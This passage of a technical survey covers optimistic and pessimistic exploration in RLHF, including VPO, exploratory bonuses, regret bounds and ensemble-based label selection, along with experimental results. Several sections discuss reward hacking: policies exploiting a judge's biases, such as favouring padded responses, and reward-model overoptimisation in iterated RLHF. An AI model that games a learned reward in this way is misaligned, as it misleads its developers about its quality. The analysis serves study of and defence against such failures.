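Here π_r is the best policy for r, and Z(x) is the number that makes its probabilities sum to one. The left side is a response's reward minus its contribution to the KL penalty, and its average over π_r is J*(r) by definition. The right side is the same for every response, so the average of the left side over any other distribution of responses is also J*(r).

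They average over a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, and set the zero point of the rewards so that π_cal's average reward is zero. The reward term then disappears:

$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The comparison loss also needs no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative to the usual pipeline, trains the policy on the comparisons directly and treats β log(π/π_ref) as its implied reward. Combining the two gives

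$$\min_\pi\; -\sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right) + s\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The sum is the DPO loss. When s = +1 (optimism), the last term lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses, which pushes the trained policy away from the calibration policy. When s = −1 (pessimism), the term raises that probability and pulls the trained policy closer.

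A two-response example shows why this amounts to optimism. Suppose the calibration policy always answers A, so A has a reward of zero, the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and β = 1. If B's estimated reward is also zero, the best policy splits evenly between A and B and has a value of 0. If the estimate rises to 1.39, the best policy produces A only 20% of the time and has a value of 0.92, so pushing the policy away from A is the same as raising the estimate for B.

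### How the zero point can cancel the bonus

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that, for J*(r) under a KL penalty with no calibration constraint, reward fitting leads to the same set of policies with or without a bonus of this kind.

The reason is the free zero point. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the fit nor the best policy, but it raises the best achievable value by 100, so the bonus can grow without any change in how the responses compare. (Strictly, the fit then has no best solution, because a larger constant always earns a larger bonus.)

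In their proof, Li and colleagues use the closed form of J*(r) for a single prompt and replace r with the implied reward β log(π/π_ref), which fixes one zero point for each policy:

$$J^*(r) = \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log 1 = 0$$

The bonus is zero for every policy, so it cannot favour one over another.

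The same substitution works less well with some other penalties. The forward KL divergence swaps the roles of the two policies, so the bonus becomes, up to constants, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses. This average is highest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards familiar responses. Li and colleagues prove this for a broad family of divergences.

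The calibration constraint prevents both failures. Adding 100 to every score would also add 100 to the calibration policy's average, which has to stay at zero. If the reference policy also serves as the calibration policy, the bonus can't favour staying at the reference under any of these divergences. A policy that stays there has an average reward of zero and incurs no penalty, so the best achievable value is never below zero. It rises above zero whenever the reward function scores some response higher than another. The bonus therefore favours reward functions under which the policy gains by moving away from the reference. Li and colleagues' result is a serious problem for a bonus whose zero point isn't fixed, but it does not refute VPO's derivation.

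They also argue that the rejected responses from the comparisons, which VPO uses in practice in place of the calibration policy, do not satisfy the zero-average condition. That seems only partly right, because one can always shift the scores to make their average over a given distribution zero. The bigger problem is that the rejected responses come from policies that keep changing during training, whereas VPO's theory assumes a calibration policy fixed in advance.

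### A bonus for rare responses

Li and colleagues instead propose a test for exploration bonuses that doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. The bonus should more strongly favour responses that earlier policies produced less often. Since the combined distribution of all earlier policies is hard to compute, they use the reference policy in its place.

Their general exploratory bonus passes this test by making the reward inside J* depend on the reference policy as well, which offsets the pull of the penalty. After simplification it is

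$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u f'(u) - f(u)\big]$$

where f is the function that defines the divergence and u is a function that the designer chooses. If u depends only on the policy's probability π(y | x), it has to fall as that probability rises and stay above a minimum that depends on the divergence. With the usual KL penalty, the expression in brackets reduces to u plus a constant. Choosing u = 2 − π(y | x) then gives a bonus of −π(y | x), averaged over the reference policy's responses, so the policy loses bonus for putting probability on whatever the reference often produces.

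Suppose the reference policy produces three responses 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and the current policy still equals it. Moving one percentage point from the most common response to the rarest raises this bonus by 0.0065 (before multiplying by β). The same small move, or one in any other direction, barely changes VPO's term when the reference is the calibration policy. VPO's term strengthens departures from the reference once the comparisons have started them. It still passes the test, and Li and colleagues treat the practical versions of VPO and two similar methods as special cases of their own bonus.

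The test uses rarity in place of uncertainty, but a response can be rare even when there is little doubt about its quality. A string of random characters is at least as rare under the reference policy as an original and correct proof, so the bonus encourages both. Unlike an upper-confidence margin, the bonus doesn't shrink after people have judged a response many times, so the comparisons that count against a bad response still have to outweigh it.

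*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases the bonus on the comparison history instead. It gives each pair of responses a margin that reflects how uncertain the difference between their rewards is, given the comparisons so far. This is closer to the original idea of an upper confidence bound.

### When comparisons carry little information

Mei and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, VPO's regret grows like √T, as in the bandit argument. But their bound also contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000.

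*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces such exponential factors to the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose two good responses are worth 10 and 8, and annotators compare each of them with a bad response worth 0. The response worth 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the one worth 8 about once in 3,000, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If annotators compare the two good responses directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a handful of judgements would usually be enough. How much an explorer learns about a response therefore also depends on which response it is compared with.

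Optimistic methods can choose poor responses to compare against. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) construct a case with one good response worth 1 and two bad ones worth 0. The reference policy produces all three equally often, while the calibration policy mostly produces the good one. VPO draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy, so the first comparison leaves out the good response with probability 4/9.

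When that happens, the data don't show how the good response compares with the other two. The highest achievable value then comes from assuming that at least one of the bad responses is as good as possible and that the good one is worth nothing. The new policy almost never produces the good response, so people keep comparing the two bad ones. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy loses at least half a point in every round after the first, for about exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the method allows. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

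The exponential factor is therefore a weakness of the method, not just of the proof. Optimism directed the method at the right uncertainty, which was how the bad responses compare with the good one, but the comparisons did not reduce that uncertainty.

Drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy fails to fix this when the reference policy is poor. In a second example from Li and Yan, two responses are worth r_max and r_max − 2, and the reference policy almost always produces a third response worth 0. Both good responses beat the third in nearly every comparison, so the data provide little evidence about which of the two is better. If the reference policy produces the good responses rarely enough, the current policy can remain measurably worse than the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with r_max.

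### Improving the opponent

Chen and colleagues were the first to prove that online RLHF can avoid exponential dependence on the reward range. In each stage of their method, a fixed policy supplies the second response in every comparison, and the learner searches for a policy that beats it. That policy then supplies the second response in the next stage.

Suppose the best response beats the current opponent almost every time. After enough comparisons, the learner has a policy that wins nearly as often. This policy may still be far from the best, but it must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount to win that often. If rewards span a range of R_max, about R_max stages are enough to reach an opponent close to the best policy, and comparisons with that opponent are informative.

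They also change the bonus to favour reward functions that predict a high win rate against the opponent instead of a high reward. Win rates can't exceed 100%, so a reward function gets little extra bonus for scoring a response even higher when it already wins almost every time.

To get within ε of the best achievable reward, the method needs a number of comparisons proportional to

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

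apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that win probabilities are linear in the features, and that the KL penalty is very weak. The seventh power is steep. Ignoring constants, R⁷ drops below e^R only when the range exceeds about 21.5, and below e^{2R} at about 6.6. For a range of 10, the factor is ten million, compared with about 22,000 for e^R. The result shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but this bound would not help a developer whose rewards span only a few points.

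Li and Yan update the opponent in every round, comparing a response from the newest policy with one from the policy before it. The previous policy also sets the zero point, so the method now compares the same responses whose difference it is optimistic about. Their regret bound grows like

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

and depends only polynomially on the reward range and the number of possible responses. As β approaches zero this becomes √T, and at β = 1 it is T^{2/3}. They conjecture that any method without exponential factors has to accept a slower rate of this kind. Their theorem covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and language models have so many possible responses that even polynomial growth in their number makes the bound useless as an estimate. The advice to compare each policy with a recent one is more useful than the number.

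### When a KL penalty explores by itself

A KL penalty can reduce the regret much further. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse a method that adds an explicit confidence bonus to the estimated reward and compares responses from successive policies. They prove that if the estimate r is at least as high as the true reward everywhere, the best policy for r has a regret of at most

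$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

The error appears squared because the penalized objective is flat near its maximum. With the penalty, a tiny error shifts the policy's probabilities only slightly, whereas without it the same error can make the policy switch completely from one response to another. If errors shrink like 1/√n, their squares shrink like 1/n, so the total regret over T rounds grows only like log T. Over 10,000 rounds, the sum of 1/n is about 10, compared with about 198 for the sum of 1/√n.

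Wu and colleagues, whose offline results showed that a neutral rule can work under a KL penalty, prove that it also reaches log T regret online, so optimism isn't the only way to get this rate. The neutral rule works again because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the policy gives each response at least 37% of its reference probability, so it keeps trying everything the reference would, and people keep judging the results. At β = 0.1 the minimum is 0.0045%, and this accidental exploration nearly stops.

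This difference appears in the bounds, where the neutral rule has a factor of e^{1/β} and the optimistic rule has only 1/β. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the neutral rule does worse, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which exploring through the policy's own randomness can require exponentially many samples in 1/β. Optimism therefore helps most when the KL penalty is weak and the reference policy rarely produces the best responses.

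Weak penalties are common. Li and Yan mention values of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. If rewards lay between 0 and 1, the neutral rule's factor at β = 0.02 would exceed 10²¹, compared with 50 for the optimistic rule. But the optimistic bound applies only if one can compute the bonus, which means searching in every round for the two candidate reward functions that agree on past comparisons but disagree most about the new one. This search takes a lot of computation for large networks.

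## What have experiments with optimistic exploration shown?

Experimenters replace exact confidence bounds with substitutes that take less computation, such as the spread of an ensemble's scores. Some add the spread as a bonus to the reward that trains the policy, while others use it only to choose which responses to collect judgments on. The choice matters for reward hacking because a policy can learn to seek the bonus only if the bonus is part of the training reward.

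### Robots with a bonus for disagreement

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added the spread to the reward of simulated robots. A robot attempts a task, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and three reward models learn from the comparisons. Their method, RUNE, then trains the robot on

$$r_t(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + w_t\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad w_t = w_0(1-q)^t$$

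where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three models' scores for action a in situation s. The weight w starts at 0.05 and shrinks with every training step. At a decay rate q of 0.0001, one of three they tried, it halves about every 6,900 steps. The spread should also shrink as comparisons accumulate, so the bonus fades for two reasons.

The bonus is small from the start. Liang and colleagues squeeze every score into the range from −1 to 1, so the bonus can't exceed about 0.06. With the same weight in the running example, the unusual response B would rise only from 1.20 to 1.30, still below the padded response C at 1.50, whereas the max rule gives B a score of 5.0. RUNE therefore tests a slight push towards uncertain actions, which is much weaker optimism than using the highest score in an ensemble.

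The tasks came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation problems. The teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher total true reward. The table shows average final success rates over five runs, at the smaller of the two feedback budgets for each task.

| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
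| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

Some of these gains may depend on a single run. Without the bonus, Door Close has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The improvement on all seven tasks is more convincing. RUNE also learned faster than three other exploration bonuses, which reward unfamiliar situations and ignore the reward models' outputs. On Door Open, the learned reward ended up closer to the true one.

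With the smaller budgets, the comparisons stopped partway through training while the bonus continued. The bonus did no visible harm after that point, but its weight had already shrunk.

### Using uncertainty to choose what gets judged

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) left their language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged throughout. For each prompt, it wrote 100 candidate responses, and an exploration rule picked two of them to compare. Ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano learned to estimate reward from these comparisons. They measured progress by comparing the candidate with the highest learned reward against an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

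The best-performing rule, double Thompson sampling, draws one of the ten networks at random and takes the response that network scores highest. It then draws again until it gets a network with a different top-scoring response, and sends both responses for comparison. Passive sampling, the usual practice, takes two random responses.

Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000. It also beat the best rule tested that used a single reward model without uncertainty estimates. Another rule, which picks the two responses whose comparison is most uncertain, did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses that earlier feedback had shown to be poor.

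One prompt illustrates how uncertainty helped. The simulated annotator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but at some point during training both the single reward model and the ensemble predicted a preference for the second. The ensemble's confidence interval still included the right answer, so the system kept gathering relevant comparisons and corrected the error, while the single model never corrected its own.

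### A tenfold saving in labels

Much of the same team at Google DeepMind then ran a larger experiment that also trained the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension. Instead of human annotators, it used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

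Their reward model has a main head, a small network that turns the language model's internal features into a score, and 100 pairs of uncertainty heads. Each pair consists of a "prior" network, whose random weights never change, and a "differential" network, which learns from the comparisons. Each ensemble member scores a response by adding the outputs of one pair to the main head's score. On familiar responses, the differential network can learn to cancel the prior network's random output. On unfamiliar ones, it has not learned to do this, so the 100 scores vary widely. The extra heads add well under 5% to the parameter count. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar design, with an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model, and computes upper and lower bounds from the spread of their scores.

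For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Each ensemble member predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the system requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most. If half the members predict 90% and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, it is zero, because they agree that the two responses are equally likely to win. For a prompt to classify a remark about water intake as positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

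This rule avoids the zero-point problem because it uses only differences between scores from the same member. In the running example, the five models' predictions have a variance of 0.09 for B against C, 0.07 for B against A, and zero for A against C. The rule therefore sends B and C to the annotator, and double Thompson sampling would almost always do the same. A few answers would settle whether B is a discovery, but neither rule would select A and C, the pair that exposes the padding in C. Passive sampling would pick that pair a third of the time.

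The uncertainty heads do not affect the reward that trains the policy. The policy learns from the main head alone, through the signal

$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where p is the predicted probability that response y beats its rival y′, and ε is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed during online training unless they lowered the learning rate. The nudge is the same for every response, however certain its score, so it isn't an optimistic rule.

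They compared four systems with about the same number of parameters:

- **Offline RLHF** collects all its comparisons from the original policy, then trains the reward model and the policy once.
- **Periodic RLHF** retrains both after every 25,600 comparisons and uses the new policy to collect the next group.
- **Online RLHF** updates both after every 64 comparisons, with the nudge, and picks pairs at random from the 16 responses.
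- **Information-directed exploration** adds the uncertainty heads to online RLHF and uses them to pick the pairs.

The last system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction in labels reflects frequent updates and the nudge as well as uncertainty. Online RLHF is the right comparison for isolating the effect of uncertainty. It did much better than offline RLHF, but not as well as the system with uncertainty heads.

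Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. They obtained this figure by fitting a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates w after n labels, with a and b fitted separately for each method. The curve assumes that both methods keep improving towards a 100% win rate. For offline RLHF, the prediction extends 5,000 times beyond the data, so it is much weaker evidence than the measured saving.

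Picking the most uncertain pair may have worked here, after doing worse than other methods in the 2024 experiment, because the policy improved during training. Gemini Nano, used in the earlier experiment, kept producing the same mixture of good and bad candidates. The Gemma policy's candidates improved as it learned, so fewer questions were about clearly poor responses.

### Selecting labels against rewarding novelty

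Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, compared both uses of uncertainty, giving each method the same number of labels from an outside reward model. Their passive baseline was online DPO, which compared random responses from the current policy. SEA uses Thompson sampling to choose which responses to compare. COPO's training objective includes an upper-confidence bonus for responses unlike those seen before.

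The paper's own method, AERO, has each ensemble member vote for the best of 20 responses. If the members mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself; otherwise, the outside reward model provides a label.

On two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, AERO had the highest win rates for most of training. Its lead was smallest over SEA and larger over COPO and online DPO. This suggests that using uncertainty to choose what to label works better than adding a novelty bonus to the training objective. But the evidence against the bonus is limited because Singhal and colleagues had to adapt COPO to a setting it wasn't designed for.

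AERO's method of using fewer outside labels could also preserve shared errors. If the ensemble members all confidently prefer a padded answer, AERO trains the policy to prefer it without getting a label from the outside model. The reward models learn only from outside labels, so at least they aren't trained on their own predictions.

### Bonuses inside preference optimization

Cen, Mei and colleagues tested their method VPO, which builds optimism into the policy's training loss, on two language tasks. In the first, a small PaLM 2 model learned to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries and judged the results. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's, especially with a stronger bonus, but finished higher. After 5,000 steps, VPO also beat online DPO in a direct comparison, and did better with the stronger of the two bonuses.

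The second test used the chat model Zephyr-7B and prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The model PairRM labelled the responses. The evaluation used two outside benchmarks judged by a GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures a win rate corrected for length, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Training round | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
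|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO led DPO by two points on AlpacaEval after the first round, but the lead had disappeared by the second. This is compatible with faster learning, since VPO reached in one round roughly the level that DPO reached in two. However, some of the difference could arise because Cen and colleagues tried two ways of building the comparisons and reported the better result, but took the DPO figures from an earlier study.

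Li and colleagues tested VPO again alongside their own general exploratory bonus, which favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. They trained two chat models, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for three rounds. In single runs, VPO scored 0.15 points higher than passive DPO on Mistral and 1.5 points lower on Llama. Two similar bonuses from other researchers also scored higher than passive DPO on one model and lower on the other.

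The next table shows results for their own bonus under the usual KL penalty. The three versions differ in the function u, and π is the policy's probability for a response. The first two columns show win rates against the starting model, averaged over five repetitions and judged by the reward model that also provided the labels. The last two show the Llama policy's results on AlpacaEval 2 and on MATH-500, a set of maths problems.

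| Method | Mistral | Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 77.5% | 72.9% | 25.7% | 67.6% |
| u = 2 − π | 80.6% | 73.9% | 28.3% | 69.2% |
| u = 1/π | 79.7% | 74.4% | 26.1% | 68.4% |
| u = arctanh(1 − π) + 1 | 79.6% | 74.6% | 24.9% | 71.0% |

The bonus raised the win rate by 2 to 3 points on Mistral and 1 to 2 on Llama, and five of these six gains were statistically significant. However, Li and colleagues chose the strength of the bonus based on its results, while passive DPO had no corresponding setting to tune. Results on outside benchmarks are less consistent. The version with the highest Llama win rate did worse than passive DPO on AlpacaEval but did best on the maths problems. With 500 problems, sampling error alone is about two points, so only the largest maths gain is at all distinguishable from noise.

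A bonus for rare responses could encourage nonsense. To check, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the sampled responses from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). Responses averaged 1.24 under passive DPO and 1.08, 1.32 and 1.19 under the three versions of the bonus, so the bonus did not push the policy into nonsense at this strength.

The bonus helped most on problems where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took 17,000 maths problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, solved within two attempts. They then trained the model on the remaining 12,000, using an answer-checking program instead of a reward model. They measured the share of test problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

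| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| u = 2 − π | 92.8% | 64.6% | 28.2% |
| u = 1/π | 93.0% | 65.8% | 29.5% |
| u = arctanh(1 − π) + 1 | 92.8% | 64.6% | 29.4% |

This is good evidence that the bonus helps a policy find correct solutions it would otherwise miss, but weaker evidence that it helps in ordinary use, where a person usually sees only one answer. A policy can solve more problems in 16 attempts because its attempts are more varied, even if the average attempt is no better.

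### Discovery or exploitation?

These gains can come from better behaviour or from scoring mistakes, depending on where uncertainty enters training, who provides the labels, and who judges the result.

| Experiment | What uncertainty or novelty changes | Who labels | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Training reward | Program with the true reward | True task success |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Choice of pairs | Reward model | Same reward model |
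| Asghari and colleagues | Choice of pairs | Reward model | Same reward model |
| Singhal and colleagues, AERO | Choice of prompts and pairs | Reward model, or the ensemble itself | Same outside reward model; AlpacaEval 2 |
| Cen and colleagues, summaries | Policy's training loss | PaLM 2 model | Same PaLM 2 model |
| Cen and colleagues, chat | Policy's training loss | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2; MT-Bench |
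| Li and colleagues, chat | Policy's training loss | Reward model | Same reward model; AlpacaEval 2; MATH-500 |
| Li and colleagues, hard maths | Policy's training loss | Answer checker | Correct answers |

No people labelled responses in any of these experiments. When the same model labels and judges, the evaluation has the same limitation as the gold-model experiments by Coste and colleagues. It can reveal mistakes that only the learned reward model makes, but not the judge's own mistakes, such as overrating padding. A more efficient explorer could find such a weakness with fewer labels, and it would then appear to need fewer labels to learn good responses. Apart from the judge's scores, Asghari and colleagues provide only a few sample responses, including answers to a word problem that the exploring policy solved and the offline policy got wrong.

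In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that win rates judged by the labelling model can be badly misleading. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and measured their accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With DeBERTa, a small and weak judge, the trained policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model, while their benchmark accuracy could fall by more than 10%. Stronger judges were associated with smaller drops in accuracy.

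Oh and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in choosing comparisons by uncertainty, which took about 20 times as long per round as choosing at random. This is only weak evidence against the ensemble methods, which choose pairs in nearly the opposite way. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, while the ensemble methods look for pairs whose ranking is in doubt. On Gemma-2B, random and uncertainty-based selection differed least in win rate and most in stability. Random selection sometimes caused a collapse in benchmark accuracy that uncertainty-based selection avoided.

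AlpacaEval and MT-Bench provide a partly independent check on the chat experiments, since their judge did not provide the training labels. The judge could still share some of the labelling model's biases, and the length correction corrects only for length. The gains in chat are too small and inconsistent to show whether optimism mainly found better answers or answers that automated judges favour.

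The robot and hard-maths experiments measured success directly, so they can be used to distinguish discovery from exploitation. In both, a bonus in the training objective improved behaviour. But the feedback came from the true reward or from checked answers, so there were few labelling mistakes for an optimistic policy to exploit.

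## Can a system explore optimistically and still be deployed cautiously?

A developer can gather feedback with one policy and give users another. The developer can use an optimistic rule to choose which responses labellers see, refit the reward models to the new labels, and then use a pessimistic rule to choose what to deploy. Labellers will read some bad responses, but the pessimistic rule should keep most of them from users.

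### Testing one option, keeping another

Bandit theory has a version of this problem called best-arm identification. The learner samples options and then picks one, and only the quality of that final choice counts. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) points out that the usual upper-confidence-bound rule suits a different goal, keeping losses low while sampling.

LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds) is a standard method for best-arm identification. In each round, it samples the leader, which is the option with the highest average so far, and the rival with the highest upper bound. *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains that it stops when the leader's lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound. LUCB therefore uses upper bounds to choose which rival to test, but requires a high lower bound before it accepts the leader as the best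 option.

In the earlier ratings example, the ordinary response A has 900 ratings and an interval from 0.9 to 1.1. The unusual response B has a single rating of 1.2 and an interval from −1.8 to 4.2. If each new rating equals B's true value and that value is 4, two more ratings change B's interval to 1.3 to 4.8, which is entirely above A's, so LUCB stops and selects B. If the true value is −1, four more ratings change B's interval to −1.9 to 0.8, which is entirely below A's, so LUCB stops and selects A.

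If the labels run out before the intervals separate, the developer still needs a rule for choosing. At the start of the example, B has the higher average but A has the higher lower bound. *Structured Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2017) uses a variant of LUCB that treats the option with the highest lower bound as the leader, which here would be A.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, apply the same idea to comparisons. Their algorithm first picks the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound of any response. On the rating scale above, that gap is 4.2 − 0.9 = 3.3 for the prompt with A and B. It would be only 0.2 for a prompt where A was the only candidate. The algorithm then shows a labeller the response with the highest upper bound alongside a random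 one. After T comparisons, it returns the policy

$$\hat\pi_T(x) \in \arg\max_y \; \max_{t \le T} \; L_t(x,y)$$

where L_t is the lower bound after t comparisons. Mehta and colleagues prove that even on the worst prompt, this policy's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T when the reward is linear in known features.

The method doesn't carry over directly to language models. A random string of words loses to almost any real answer, so such comparisons would provide very little information. Mehta and colleagues therefore build on direct preference optimization instead, and estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network.

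A system can explore without then being deployed cautiously. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) also directs labels to the most uncertain comparisons, but its final policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward. If exploration has covered all the serious candidates, this rule will usually agree with one that picks the response with the highest lower bound. The two are more likely to differ on responses that exploration never reached, where the lower bound offers more protection.

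### One round with response B

With an ensemble of five reward models, B scores 5.0 under the max rule and goes to labellers, who compare it with A. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they would prefer A 88% of the time if B is worth −1, and would prefer B 95% of the time if it is worth 4. In either case, a majority of five labellers would favour the better response more than 98% of the time.

Suppose the developer collects enough comparisons to bring all five models' estimates close to B's true reward, and the models keep a common zero point. The developer then uses the min rule to choose what to deploy.

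| | B is worth −1 | B is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score for B before the round | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest score for B after refitting | −1.2 | 3.7 |
| Deployed, from A and B | A (worth 1) | B (worth 4) |
| Deployed, from A, B and the padded response C | C (worth 0) | B (worth 4) |

If A and B are the only options, the round gains three points per use when B is a discovery. If B is a mistake, the round takes some labelling time, but users never see B. An optimistic rule that learned from users would have shown them B several times before rejecting it.

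In the last row, however, B is bad and the min rule deploys the padded response C, because all five models still score it at about 1.5 and nobody has judged it. Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic half of the procedure detects this error, so the developer also has to send labellers the response that the min rule is about to deploy.

### When the users provide the feedback

Sometimes the only informative feedback comes from real use, such as clicks on an advertisement. Users then get some worse results while the system explores, and whether the later gains justify this depends on how long the system will run.

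*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a learner that starts with a fixed dataset and then acts for a number of rounds. The paper's algorithm, OTO, picks the option with the highest upper bound while its exploration budget is positive, and the one with the highest lower bound otherwise. Each cautious round adds a small allowance to the budget, and each exploratory choice reduces it if that choice's lower bound is below a safe benchmark. The budget also includes the allowance for rounds still to come.

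For example, if A's lower bound is 0.9, B's is −1.8, the benchmark is 0.8 and the allowance is 0.1 per round, trying B once uses 2.6 of the budget, or 26 rounds' allowance. OTO tries B immediately if 100 rounds remain, but picks A if only 20 remain, because 20 rounds' allowance is too small to cover trying B.

Sentenac and colleagues simulated 20 options, ten with 200 past observations each and ten with none. When the familiar options were the best, the lower-bound rule lost less than the upper-bound rule. When one untried option was the best, the lower-bound rule still did better over 200 rounds, but the upper-bound rule did much better over 2,000. OTO began by exploring in every case, then switched to caution in all but the 2,000-round case with an untried best option, where exploration was helping.

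The theorem also limits how far OTO can fall behind the policy that collected the data in reward. With the settings of the 2,000-round simulation, that limit is about 0.51 per round, which is more than the 0.5 the policy earned, so the simulations are better evidence for OTO than the guarantee is. The budget is also based on average reward, so a response that is usually excellent but occasionally dangerous could pass.

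### What labels can fail to correct

The round with B worked because the labellers judged B correctly. If six in ten labellers prefer the padded response C to A, the refitted models will learn that C is about 0.4 points better. More such labels narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value, so the pessimistic rule deploys C with a smaller penalty for uncertainty.

Good labels can also mislead when a model has chosen which data to collect. Sentenac and colleagues showed this with mobile advertising records. They trained a model to predict clicks, let it choose which ads to show, and used the results to train and test six new models. On held-out data from this source, all six had a lower prediction error than the original model, at 0.566 to 0.579 compared with 0.666. On an unbiased sample of ads, all six had a higher error than the original, at 0.640 to 1.063 compared with 0.394. The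 model that did best on the held-out data earned fewer clicks in simulated use than any of the three rules that kept learning from users.

A reward model can mislead developers in the same way if they check it only on responses from an earlier policy. Even labels on the current policy's responses go out of date, because further optimization changes what the policy writes.

### Does repeated relabelling correct reward hacking?

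Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well repeated relabelling keeps up with a changing policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7B gold model, the same one Coste and colleagues used, labelled the pairs. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. They ran most configurations eight times.

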